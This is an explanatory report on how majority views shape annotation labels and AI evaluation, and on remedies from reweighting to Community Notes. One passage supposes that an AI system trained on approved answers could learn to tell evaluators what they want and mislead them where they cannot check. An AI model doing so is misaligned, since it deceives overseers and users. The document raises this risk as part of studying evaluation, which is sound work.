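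Fixed answer keys work for TruthfulQA because most of its questions have well-established answers. They work less well for contested claims, where even expert labels can be wrong or ambiguous, as the fact-checkers' review for NewsBench showed. Keys can also go out of date. A 2024 key that treated the 3SUM hypothesis as true would have marked a correct answer wrong after October 2026. Each key needs at least a date and a source.

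A tester can ask a model for the probability that an unsettled claim is true, then grade the answer once the claim is settled. If one model had given the 3SUM hypothesis a 95% chance in 2024 and another had given it 60%, their squared errors after the refutation would have been 0.90 and 0.36. A single claim is weak evidence of which model is better, but a few hundred would be much stronger evidence. The drawback is that the tester has to wait for claims to be settled, which may never happen for moral claims.

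Models can already be tested on how well they match public opinion. *SimBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets on moral dilemmas, economic games and psychological questionnaires, and scores models on how well they predict the answers of groups of people. This is the right test for a model that stands in for survey respondents, but a poor one for an assistant that people ask about facts, because it would reward the assistant for giving the same wrong answers that people give.

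*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards of AI honesty, suggests that an AI system could handle contested claims by reporting the results of expert surveys. A tester can check the statement "most specialists think so" against the survey even when the underlying question is open. The statement also stays correct if the specialists turn out to be wrong, as do the assertion records that Bengio and colleagues propose.

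The suggestion requires that someone has surveyed the right experts. For most contested claims nobody has, and people who disagree about a claim often disagree about who counts as an expert on it. A model also needs to know the survey results. Ni and colleagues came closest to testing this when they asked models for percentages, though these concerned ordinary raters rather than experts. On randomly chosen items, where people mostly agreed, the chat models that reasoned step by step were still off by 20 to 25 points on average. An assistant that made errors of that size when describing public disagreement from memory could report a narrow majority as a large one.

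A tester should therefore grade the parts of an answer separately, checking statements of fact against evidence, probabilities against later outcomes, and statements about opinion against a named survey of a named population. The tester should also check the share of people the answer assigns to each view, because an answer that only mentions both sides makes a 97/3 split sound like a 50/50 one. For the coffee claim, a good answer would separate the finding that coffee drinkers live longer from the claim that coffee is the cause, give a probability for the causal claim, and report expert opinion only if someone has measured it.

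## How the majority's view enters the data and the model

Majority bias covers two faults. Sometimes most raters are wrong about a fact, as with Sydney, and the label repeats their mistake. At other times no single answer is correct, but the label reflects little besides the largest group's view. Whether a joke is insulting can be such a case, because people may disagree about it without anyone being mistaken.

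The faults can overlap when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. For example, outsiders may mistake a friendly phrase in African American English for an insult, and people who speak the dialect are better judges of what the phrase means. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement is therefore valuable in objective tasks as well as subjective ones. Xu and Jurgens warn that non-experts can outvote experts on complex tasks. But giving a minority more weight improves an estimate of a fact only if the minority is better informed.

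### One claim and two groups

Suppose 100 people judge the claim "This joke is insulting".

| | Group X | Group Y | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Said "true" | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Share | 20% | 90% | 27% |

The hard label is "false", which doesn't reflect group Y's view at all. The soft label is 27% true. If each group counts equally, the soft label becomes 55%, the average of 20% and 90%.

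The soft label preserves some of the minority's view, but it weights each group by its size: $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. Group Y can therefore move the label by only ten percentage points, from 18% if everyone in the group says "false" to 28% if everyone says "true". The label also doesn't show who disagrees, because it would be the same if 27% of each group had said "true". Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, make this criticism of datasets that publish only the share of raters behind each label.

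The 55% figure is not automatically better, because it gives each member of group Y nine times the weight of a member of group X and depends on how the researcher defines the groups. If the researcher split group X into two groups with the same views, weighting the three groups equally would give 43%. The 27% figure estimates how a random member of this population would judge the joke, while the 55% figure describes an imaginary population in which the groups are the same size. For a factual claim, neither number would be the probability that the claim is true.

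Majority bias can enter when a project recruits raters, when it combines their verdicts, when a model learns from the result, and when the model chooses an answer.

### Who is recruited

A small panel can miss a minority even if recruitment is fair. If a project draws five people at random from a population that is 10% group Y, the chance that none of them belongs to group Y is $0.9^5$, or 59%.

Recruitment is rarely that fair, and outsiders often can't check it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate-speech datasets and found that 78 of them, more than half, reported nothing about their raters' demographics. Only three reported raters' political leanings.

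The crowd workers who gave feedback for OpenAI's early InstructGPT models were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65, according to OpenAI's account as reported in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested an Anthropic model whose feedback came mainly from North Americans who roughly matched the US census. Such a group can represent one country well and still leave out most of the world.

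### How the ratings are combined

*Web(er) of Hate* counted 48 datasets that used a simple majority vote and nine that discarded items on which raters disagreed. Discarding those items can remove the cases that divide groups. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that averaging weakens a minority's influence rather than eliminating it as majority voting does.

Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well majority labels matched each rater's own answers in eight tasks from three datasets. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When raters marked whether a text expressed disgust, kappa with the majority label was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters. When they judged whether texts were positive, it was below 0.3 for more than 450 of 1,481 raters. Some of these raters may have been careless, so low agreement alone doesn't show that majority voting excluded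 a reasonable view.

They also compared social groups in the second of these tasks. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, compared with 0.37 for Black raters. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences between men and women and between political groups were not. The gap of 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The study is better evidence that majority labels fit many individuals badly than that they fit one racial group much worse than another.

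### What the loss rewards

A model that fits the soft label perfectly still fits one group better than the other. We can measure the difference using the KL divergence between the model's predictions and each group's own answers.

| Model's probability for "true" | Divergence from group X | Divergence from group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (close to the hard label) | 0.43 | 3.82 |
| 0.27 (soft label) | 0.01 | 0.88 |
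| 0.55 (equal weight for each group) | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Training on soft labels reduces the model's misfit to group Y by more than three quarters compared with a model whose predictions are near the hard label. The soft-label model also fits group X almost perfectly, because nine tenths of the ratings come from that group.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested whether Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, matched some raters better than others. They compared its scores with 173 people's ratings of 571 social media posts. On posts hostile to Black people, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). On posts in African American English, its scores were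 significantly closer to the ratings of people who believed in one "correct" English. The comparison can't show whether recruitment, aggregation or training caused these differences.

Training on human feedback can also change which groups a language model's answers resemble. Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and compared the models' probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions grows. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained on human feedback.

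| Political group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The newer model matched liberals better than conservatives, but it matched every group worse than the older model did, so "left-leaning" only partly describes it. All 60 groups were also closer to the general public than any of the nine models was.

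It is unclear how much of this the feedback caused, since the two models may differ in other ways. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training in their model and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled.

### How the model chooses its answer

A model that has learned the soft label exactly can still leave the minority view out of its answers. If it gives "true" a probability of 0.27 and always picks the more probable answer, its answer is always "false", just like that of a model trained on the hard label.

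Santurkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in text-davinci-003, which typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, usually the most common view among liberals and moderates. Real liberals were much more divided. The Anthropic model gave a 1.35% probability to the answer that a strong economy matters more than a good democracy, which 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose. Its answer therefore didn't reflect opinion even in the United States, which supplied most of its feedback.

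A more recent study, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a model's knowledge of public opinion from the answers it gives. It compared three base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that their developers had trained further as assistants. The models either answered 59 economic survey questions repeatedly as individual respondents or estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer. The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey results for the US public and six groups within it. Giving every answer an equal share would produce a distance of 0.271.

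| Model | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, assistant | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The assistants' individual answers were much less varied than people's, and farther from the surveys than equal shares. On this measure, the base models' individual answers were about as far from the surveys as equal shares. When they stated percentages, two of the three assistants did better than their base versions, so the training had not erased their information about disagreement. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, reached 0.142 on stated percentages.

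Asking an assistant to play a member of a group introduces another distortion. The assistants in this study roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Exaggeration also appeared in earlier work by Durmus and colleagues, whose model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% when asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. Only about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

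The problem persists in newer models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had GPT-6-sol and five other models answer eight survey questions as 640 invented citizens, and their answers did not match those of the real populations. Reweighting the citizens by sex, age, education and region made little difference for GPT-6-sol.

### Which countries' opinions models match

Durmus and colleagues asked their model 2,556 questions from international surveys. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers closest to those of people in Russia.

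In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models, 66 countries and 144 questions. They asked each model for percentages and used the same score as Santurkar and colleagues. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar, and it did not match China especially well. A developer's location is evidently a poor guide to whose opinions its model reflects. Liu and colleagues suspect that the large amount of English and Spanish text online partly explains these results.

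Using a country's own language helped more in this study than in the earlier one, improving the match in over 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method. For GPT-5 and China, the score rose from 0.83 in English to 0.86 in Chinese, and to 0.90 when the prompt also included examples of Chinese survey results. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and asked the questions differently.

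Some countries also score higher simply because their opinions are closer to the world average. Liu and colleagues checked for this by using the average of all countries as a baseline. For most countries, especially developing ones, this average was a closer match than DeepSeek-R1.

### How much a rater's group predicts

These comparisons concern averages, and inferring an individual's ratings from them would be a mistake that social scientists call the ecological fallacy. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets about subjective qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Everything the datasets recorded about the raters, including some attitudes and habits, explained at most 10.6% of the variance in ratings. Similar information explained about 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

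Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used toxicity ratings from 5,002 people. They gave a model extra layers for groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, then compared it with a model whose groups were assigned at random. The model with real groups did not perform significantly better. But both models also had a separate output layer for each rater, so they could learn individual rating habits without information about anyone's group.

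In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later removed that complication by testing models on raters who were not in the training data. They trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Adding raters' age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for raters in the training data, mainly by helping it identify people with unusual combinations of traits. For new raters, adding this information gave almost no improvement over using the text alone.

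Raters' beliefs can matter more than their demographic categories. Sap and colleagues also had 641 people rate 15 posts. Raters who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts hostile to Black people as less racist (r = −0.57), as did more conservative raters (r = −0.44), but Black and white raters did not differ significantly. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed two full datasets of harmful language and found that no rater characteristic had a reliable effect by itself. Some had an effect in combination with features of the text. In one dataset, for example, the number of hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's.

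By contrast, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found a notable effect of age in one of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed, and strong effects in some others. The statistical method may account for part of the difference in results, because Maurer and colleagues allowed each rater to be generally stricter or more lenient, which leaves less variation for age to explain.

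A low share of explained variance also doesn't show that a small group is well represented. For one claim, if a fraction $p$ of raters belong to group Y, the groups' shares of "true" are $s_X$ and $s_Y$, and the overall share is $m$, then group membership explains the fraction

$$\frac{p(1-p)(s_X-s_Y)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

In the joke example, group membership explains only 22% of the variance, although the groups' shares are 70 points apart. If half of group Y had said "true", the gap would still be 30 points, but group membership would explain less than 5%. These fractions are small because group Y is small. A majority label can therefore misrepresent a group even when demographics barely help predict one person's rating.

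*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in whether people labelled them sexist, yet Black raters' odds of choosing that label were 5.5 times those of white raters.

Most of this research is about offensive language. The closest evidence on contested claims comes from *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), in which people labelled posts about US elections. Political ideology was most strongly associated with the label "speculation" (Cramér's V of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1), while most demographic associations were small. Whether a rater calls a post speculation depends partly on what they regard as established. Political differences may therefore matter more for contested claims than for offensive language, but one dataset isn't enough to show that.

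### "Accepted" instead of "true"

Even if a panel is perfectly representative, an AI system trained on its verdicts learns what people accept, which is not always true. Sixteenth-century physicians would have rated leeches highly as a cure for fever, and a system trained on those ratings would have recommended them. Soft labels would have helped little if few physicians disagreed.

Rewarding a system for approved answers might also cause harm beyond disputed claims. The system could learn to say whatever its evaluators would approve of, and it might then mislead them on questions they can't check. This risk may be smaller if most questions, such as whether a program runs or a chemical dissolves, involve little controversy, because evaluators would then approve of the true answer. But when the true answer is also the approved one, good results don't show whether the system has learned to aim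 for truth or approval.

One safeguard against political capture, discussed in connection with the *Truthful AI* proposal, is to use several independent evaluators. If a university, a public agency and a volunteer group each grade the same system, a political faction would have to capture all three to control every grade. Users who saw conflicting grades would also know that at least one evaluator may be biased.

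This is a good reply to the danger of capture, although adding evaluators makes it more likely that at least one is captured, and users may choose whichever evaluator shares their politics. It is a much weaker reply to errors that everyone shares. Independent panels of sixteenth-century physicians would all have approved of leeches, and independent panels of computer scientists would probably have accepted the 3SUM hypothesis in 2024. The surprisingly popular method is also weak against shared errors.

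Tests that don't depend on anyone's opinion protect better against evaluators' bias. A program either runs or crashes, and a computer can check a formal proof. Prediction markets have the same advantage when an event will soon settle the question. But no event will soon settle what causes income differences between two groups, and evaluators are often most likely to be biased on questions like that.

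### False balance

Efforts to protect minority views can lead to the opposite error, false balance: giving a refuted claim a substantial percentage because many people believe it. Suppose the claim in the group example had been "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and group Y had learned it from a faulty textbook. A developer who read the soft label as the probability that the claim is true would give it 27%, which is already far too high. Weighting the groups equally would raise it to 55%. The hard label, "false", would be correct. Equal weighting represents group Y more fairly on whether a joke is insulting, but here it would spread the textbook's mistake.

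Researchers who want AI systems to reflect many views recognise the danger. Santurkar and colleagues warn that an exact match with public opinion may be undesirable, and advise developers not to treat the paper's scores as a target. Fazelpour and Fleisher defend only disagreement that is relevant to the task. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model meant to present a range of views needs validity as well as coverage, and asks whether people "actually support or regard as defensible" the views it presents. Because of the word "or", the view that the Earth is flat could meet this criterion simply because many people support it.

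Requiring every view to be defensible would close the gap, but someone would have to decide which views qualify. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the choice of judges affects the result. If a developer had excluded every view that most specialists rejected, a model in 2024 would have ruled out the possibility that the 3SUM hypothesis was false.

A better test is how the claim was refuted. Anyone can check Australia's capital in an official source, and a computer has checked the proof that the 3SUM hypothesis is false. No number of believers should raise the probability of either refuted claim, but new evidence could. The specialists were confident in the hypothesis in 2024 because researchers had long failed to find a faster algorithm. That justified giving the opposing view a low probability, but not excluding it. Nobody has refuted the claim that moderate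 coffee drinking lengthens life, so a developer has no grounds for excluding either side.

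## Ways to keep minority views from being outvoted

In the joke example, 20% of the 90 raters in group X and 90% of the 10 raters in group Y called the joke insulting, so the hard label was "false". A developer can give group Y more influence by changing who rates, by storing an answer for each group, by choosing whose predicted verdicts count, or by requiring agreement between opposing camps. Each remedy relies on an assumption about the raters, and most can do harm when the claim is factual.

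### Recruiting and reweighting

A project can recruit raters in the same proportions as the population the label should describe, or in equal numbers, as Allen and colleagues did with Democrats and Republicans. If the ratings already exist, the developer can reweight them. Let $W_g$ be group $g$'s share of the target population, $n_g$ the number of its raters out of $n$ in total, and $\bar y_g$ the share of them who said "true". The reweighted share is

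$$\hat p = \sum_g W_g\,\bar y_g$$

which is the same as counting each rater in group $g$ with the weight $w_g = W_g n / n_g$.

Suppose 30% of a website's users belong to group Y, but only three of its 100 raters do. To match the users, each of the three gets a weight of 10, and each rater from group X gets a weight of 0.72. If 20% of group X and 90% of group Y would say "true", as before, the correct figure for the website is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 41\%$. The estimate will be about 44% if all three raters from group Y say "true", and 34% if one of them misreads the question and answers "false". The same mistake by a rater from group X would change the estimate by less than one point.

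Unequal weights also make the whole panel less informative. If answers vary equally within both groups, the weighted average is as precise as an unweighted one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{350} \approx 29$$

raters. With 30 raters from group Y and 70 from group X, nobody would need a weight, and a slip by anyone would move the estimate by one point. Reweighting is also impossible for items that nobody from the group has rated. If five people from the original panel rated each item, that would be about 86% of the items.

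The method assumes that the group's raters resemble the rest of the group. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that people can belong to a marginalised group without having the knowledge that its experiences can give, so filling a quota may not bring in that knowledge. A small group can also still be outvoted when the weights are accurate, because they count it in proportion to its size.

### A separate answer for each group

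A dataset can avoid the vote between groups by storing 20% for group X and 90% for group Y. The difficulty is that one careless person can badly distort the figure for a small group. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove careless answers without removing real differences between groups. Their model resembles Dawid and Skene's, but each item $i$ has a separate hidden answer $T_{ik}$ for each group $k$. Rater $j$ gives the group's answer with probability $\theta_j$ and otherwise answers carelessly, choosing answer $a$ with probability $\xi_j(a)$:

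$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ answers } a) = \theta_j\,[a = T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

Suppose four raters from group X answer "false" and one from group Y answers "true". Each is careful 90% of the time and guesses at random otherwise, so each gives their own group's answer 95% of the time. A model that assumes a single true answer would put the odds of "true" at $19 \times (1/19)^4$, or 1 to 6,859. NUTMEG would give a 95% probability that group Y's answer is "true". But it has to estimate how careful group Y's rater is from other items, because no one else in the group rated this one.

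Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five ratings for each of 500 items. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers at every level of disagreement between the groups, while majority voting and four older models got more of them wrong as disagreement rose. NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one true answer per item. The test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated raters' behaviour matched its assumptions exactly.

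In a second simulation, five ratings per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's answers when it made up 30% of the raters. When it made up 10%, the same accuracy required more than 15 ratings per item. In both cases, each item needed at least about 1.5 minority raters on average, so recruiting more minority raters is far cheaper than enlarging the whole panel.

The results on real ratings were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained language models on several versions of the labels and compared their predictions with ratings from new raters, grouped by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels matched the groups' ratings best, even better than a model trained on every rater's separate answers. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others, perhaps because the groups did not differ systematically.

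NUTMEG also leaves minorities within each group open to being outvoted. It assumes one answer per group, so it would treat the 20% of group X who found the joke insulting as careless, although they may simply disagree with the rest. It also can't detect mistakes that a whole group shares. If everyone in a group believed that Sydney is Australia's capital, the model would record "true" as that group's answer and rate its members as careful.

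### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose ratings count after the ratings have been collected. A network predicts how each rater would rate a new comment they haven't seen, based on the comment's text, the rater's earlier ratings and the groups the rater belongs to. The developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example by reserving six seats for women. The program draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median jury's result and how often the juries disagreed.

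Five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each of the dataset's 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual habits reduced it to 0.61. About two thirds of the gain came from information about individuals rather than groups, which fits the weak demographic effects described in the previous section. The improvement was largest where the standard classifier did worst. For Black raters, the standard classifier's average error was 1.12, compared with 0.65 for jury learning.

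Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-White jurors in these designs was 2.9 times the share of non-White raters in the original dataset. Using these juries changed about 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic. Most of the changed decisions were about comments that had divided the original raters more than usual. This shows that the choice of jury affects the decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

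In the joke example, the expected share for "insulting" is 49% if group Y has five of the twelve seats and 55% if it has six, so whoever assigns the last seat decides the verdict. Gordon and colleagues give that choice to the developer, although they suggest involving the community, publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries. They acknowledge that a developer could select racist jurors, and that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. In an American court, the two sides argue over who sits on the jury, but a developer faces no such opposition unless the company arranges it.

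Jury learning also requires personal information, such as race or sexual orientation, that raters may not want a company to keep. The method suits questions like whether a comment is insulting, where a community may reasonably want its own members to judge. It is much harder to justify for factual claims unless jurors are chosen for their relevant knowledge.

### Agreement across opposing camps

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, doesn't need to know anyone's group. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Researchers call this "bridging". The core of the method is a formula that predicts the rating user $u$ gives to note $n$:

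$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates, and $f_u$ is the user's position on a line that the program learns from past ratings. Users who tend to rate notes alike end up close together on the line, which mostly corresponds to left and right in politics. The note's position on the line is $f_n$, and $i_n$ is the support for the note that shared viewpoints don't explain. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that $i_n$ usually has to exceed 0.40 for X to publish the note.

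The program fits these numbers together to minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times as large as the one on $f_n$, so the program uses a shared viewpoint to explain support for a note where it can. If we know the users' positions, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to its ratings. The line's slope is $f_n$, and its height at the centre, minus the baseline, is $i_n$. This example ignores the penalties, assumes equally generous users and sets the baseline at 0.2.

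| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from 90 users at $f_u = -0.5$ | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from 10 users at $f_u = 0.5$ | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Slope, $f_n$ | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Height at the centre | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Score, $i_n$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Published? | no | yes |

Note A has the higher average rating but the lower score. The line passes through both camps' averages whatever their sizes, so the score is the same as if each camp had one vote. This protects a small camp from being outvoted, but it also gives that camp a veto. If note A is an accurate correction that the smaller camp refuses to accept, it fails just as propaganda would.

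The score also measures helpfulness rather than truth. Users may rate an accurate note unhelpful because the post was obviously a joke. A developer who labelled published notes "true" and unpublished ones "false" would therefore mislabel many accurate notes as false. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, warns that bridging may neglect claims that are verifiably true or false but contentious.

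The model is also limited by placing users on a single line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted it to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of division, largely independent of politics, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided users politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided users least along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second line to the model would not automatically get the most divisive of these notes published, because their scores were just as low in a model that included it. Someone would still have to decide which disagreements a note must bridge.

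### What Community Notes publishes

The notes that X publishes seem to be accurate, at least on one well-studied topic. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Most of the paper's authors work on the programme, but other researchers conducted the cited studies.

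Coverage is much weaker, especially on the claims that people contest most. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed only 10% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared as new ratings came in. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear. Once a note was public, people who usually agreed with its author rated it more favourably, people who usually disagreed rated it less favourably, and the agreement that had got it published often broke down. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which reviews the programme's first four years, reports that accurate notes are less likely to reach "helpful" status on more polarising subjects.

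Many notes also arrive late. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025, by which time most people who will see a post have usually seen it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (November 2026) still described notes as often appearing after much of a post's circulation.

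### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. X opened the programme to AI writers on this basis in September 2025. A year later, according to Miller and colleagues, 86% more notes were reaching "helpful" status each day. X's own AI writer produced 52% of such notes in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time.

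An outside test suggests that users like AI notes, though how much varies by political leaning. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had an AI system write 1,614 notes and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning users rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and right-leaning users about 0.01 higher. Among users who had criticisms, 37% called an AI note unnecessary, compared with 26% for human notes, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this difference partly to timing, because AI writers had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it.

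People still decide which notes appear, but their past decisions now affect which notes the AI proposes. X trained one of its writing models on what users had found helpful. Another model predicts whether a draft will succeed and discards weak ones, and a third can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it looks likely to fail. These steps save volunteers' time, but they probably also lead the AI to withdraw, or never propose, some accurate corrections that one camp dislikes. Nobody can count the corrections that users never saw.

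### The four remedies on two claims

To compare the remedies, suppose that group Y is 10% of the population and that the two groups split on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" exactly as they do on the joke. For cross-camp scoring, suppose also that the groups are the two camps in the note example and that people rate the claim itself.

| Remedy | Result for either claim | For the joke | For Sydney |
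|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting to the population | 27% true | accurate, but hides who disagrees | too high if read as a probability |
| One answer per group | X "false", Y "true" | shows the split | records a mistake as a group's view |
| Jury with six seats each | 55%, so "true" | defensible if Y is the joke's target | wrong |
| Cross-camp score | 0.35, so not endorsed | no verdict | correctly withholds support |

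Each remedy uses only the verdicts and the raters' groups or positions, so it gives the same result for both claims, even though one is about people's reactions and the other is about a fact. The developer has to make that distinction before choosing a remedy.

For the joke, separate answers are the most informative, since they show that most of one group is insulted and most of the other is not. For a factual claim, the same split is better treated as a reason to look for evidence. Cross-camp scoring is the safest of the four methods if endorsing a false claim would do more harm than endorsing nothing, but it would also fail to endorse a true claim that one group rejects. If 80% of group X and 10% of group Y affirm that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the claim scores 0.25 and fails too.

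### Organised raters

Giving some raters extra influence also gives people a reason to pose as them. In the reweighting example, someone who falsely claims to be in group Y gets about 14 times the influence of a rater from group X. NUTMEG can discount one careless rater, but identical answers from a few organised raters in a small group would look like that group's honest consensus. Jury learning's median limits the effect of a few odd jurors, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a jury to get a particular result.

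Community Notes is harder to deceive in this way because users can't declare which camp they belong to, but it is still vulnerable. Selvam and colleagues calculated from X's data that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the notes in the lower-scoring half over the publication threshold. The calculation covered only the core formula, not X's other safeguards, such as its detection of accounts that vote together suspiciously often. X, where several of the researchers work, has since added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings X asked people to give, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much.

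Blocking a note should be easier than promoting one, because the attackers need to represent only one camp. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated raters could suppress 90% of the helpful notes from one side by voting them down. To do so, they had to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the others were. Andreou and Sirivianos's data include more than a million raters, so even 5% would be over 50,000 accounts. But real attackers would need far fewer if they targeted only a few notes, or a language with few volunteers.

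X's new check works because organised raters can't choose which notes X asks them about. A project that pays its raters can go further by assigning every claim at random and accepting no other ratings. It can also confirm people's group membership before they know which claims they will see. A platform that relies entirely on volunteers who rate whatever they like can't do either.
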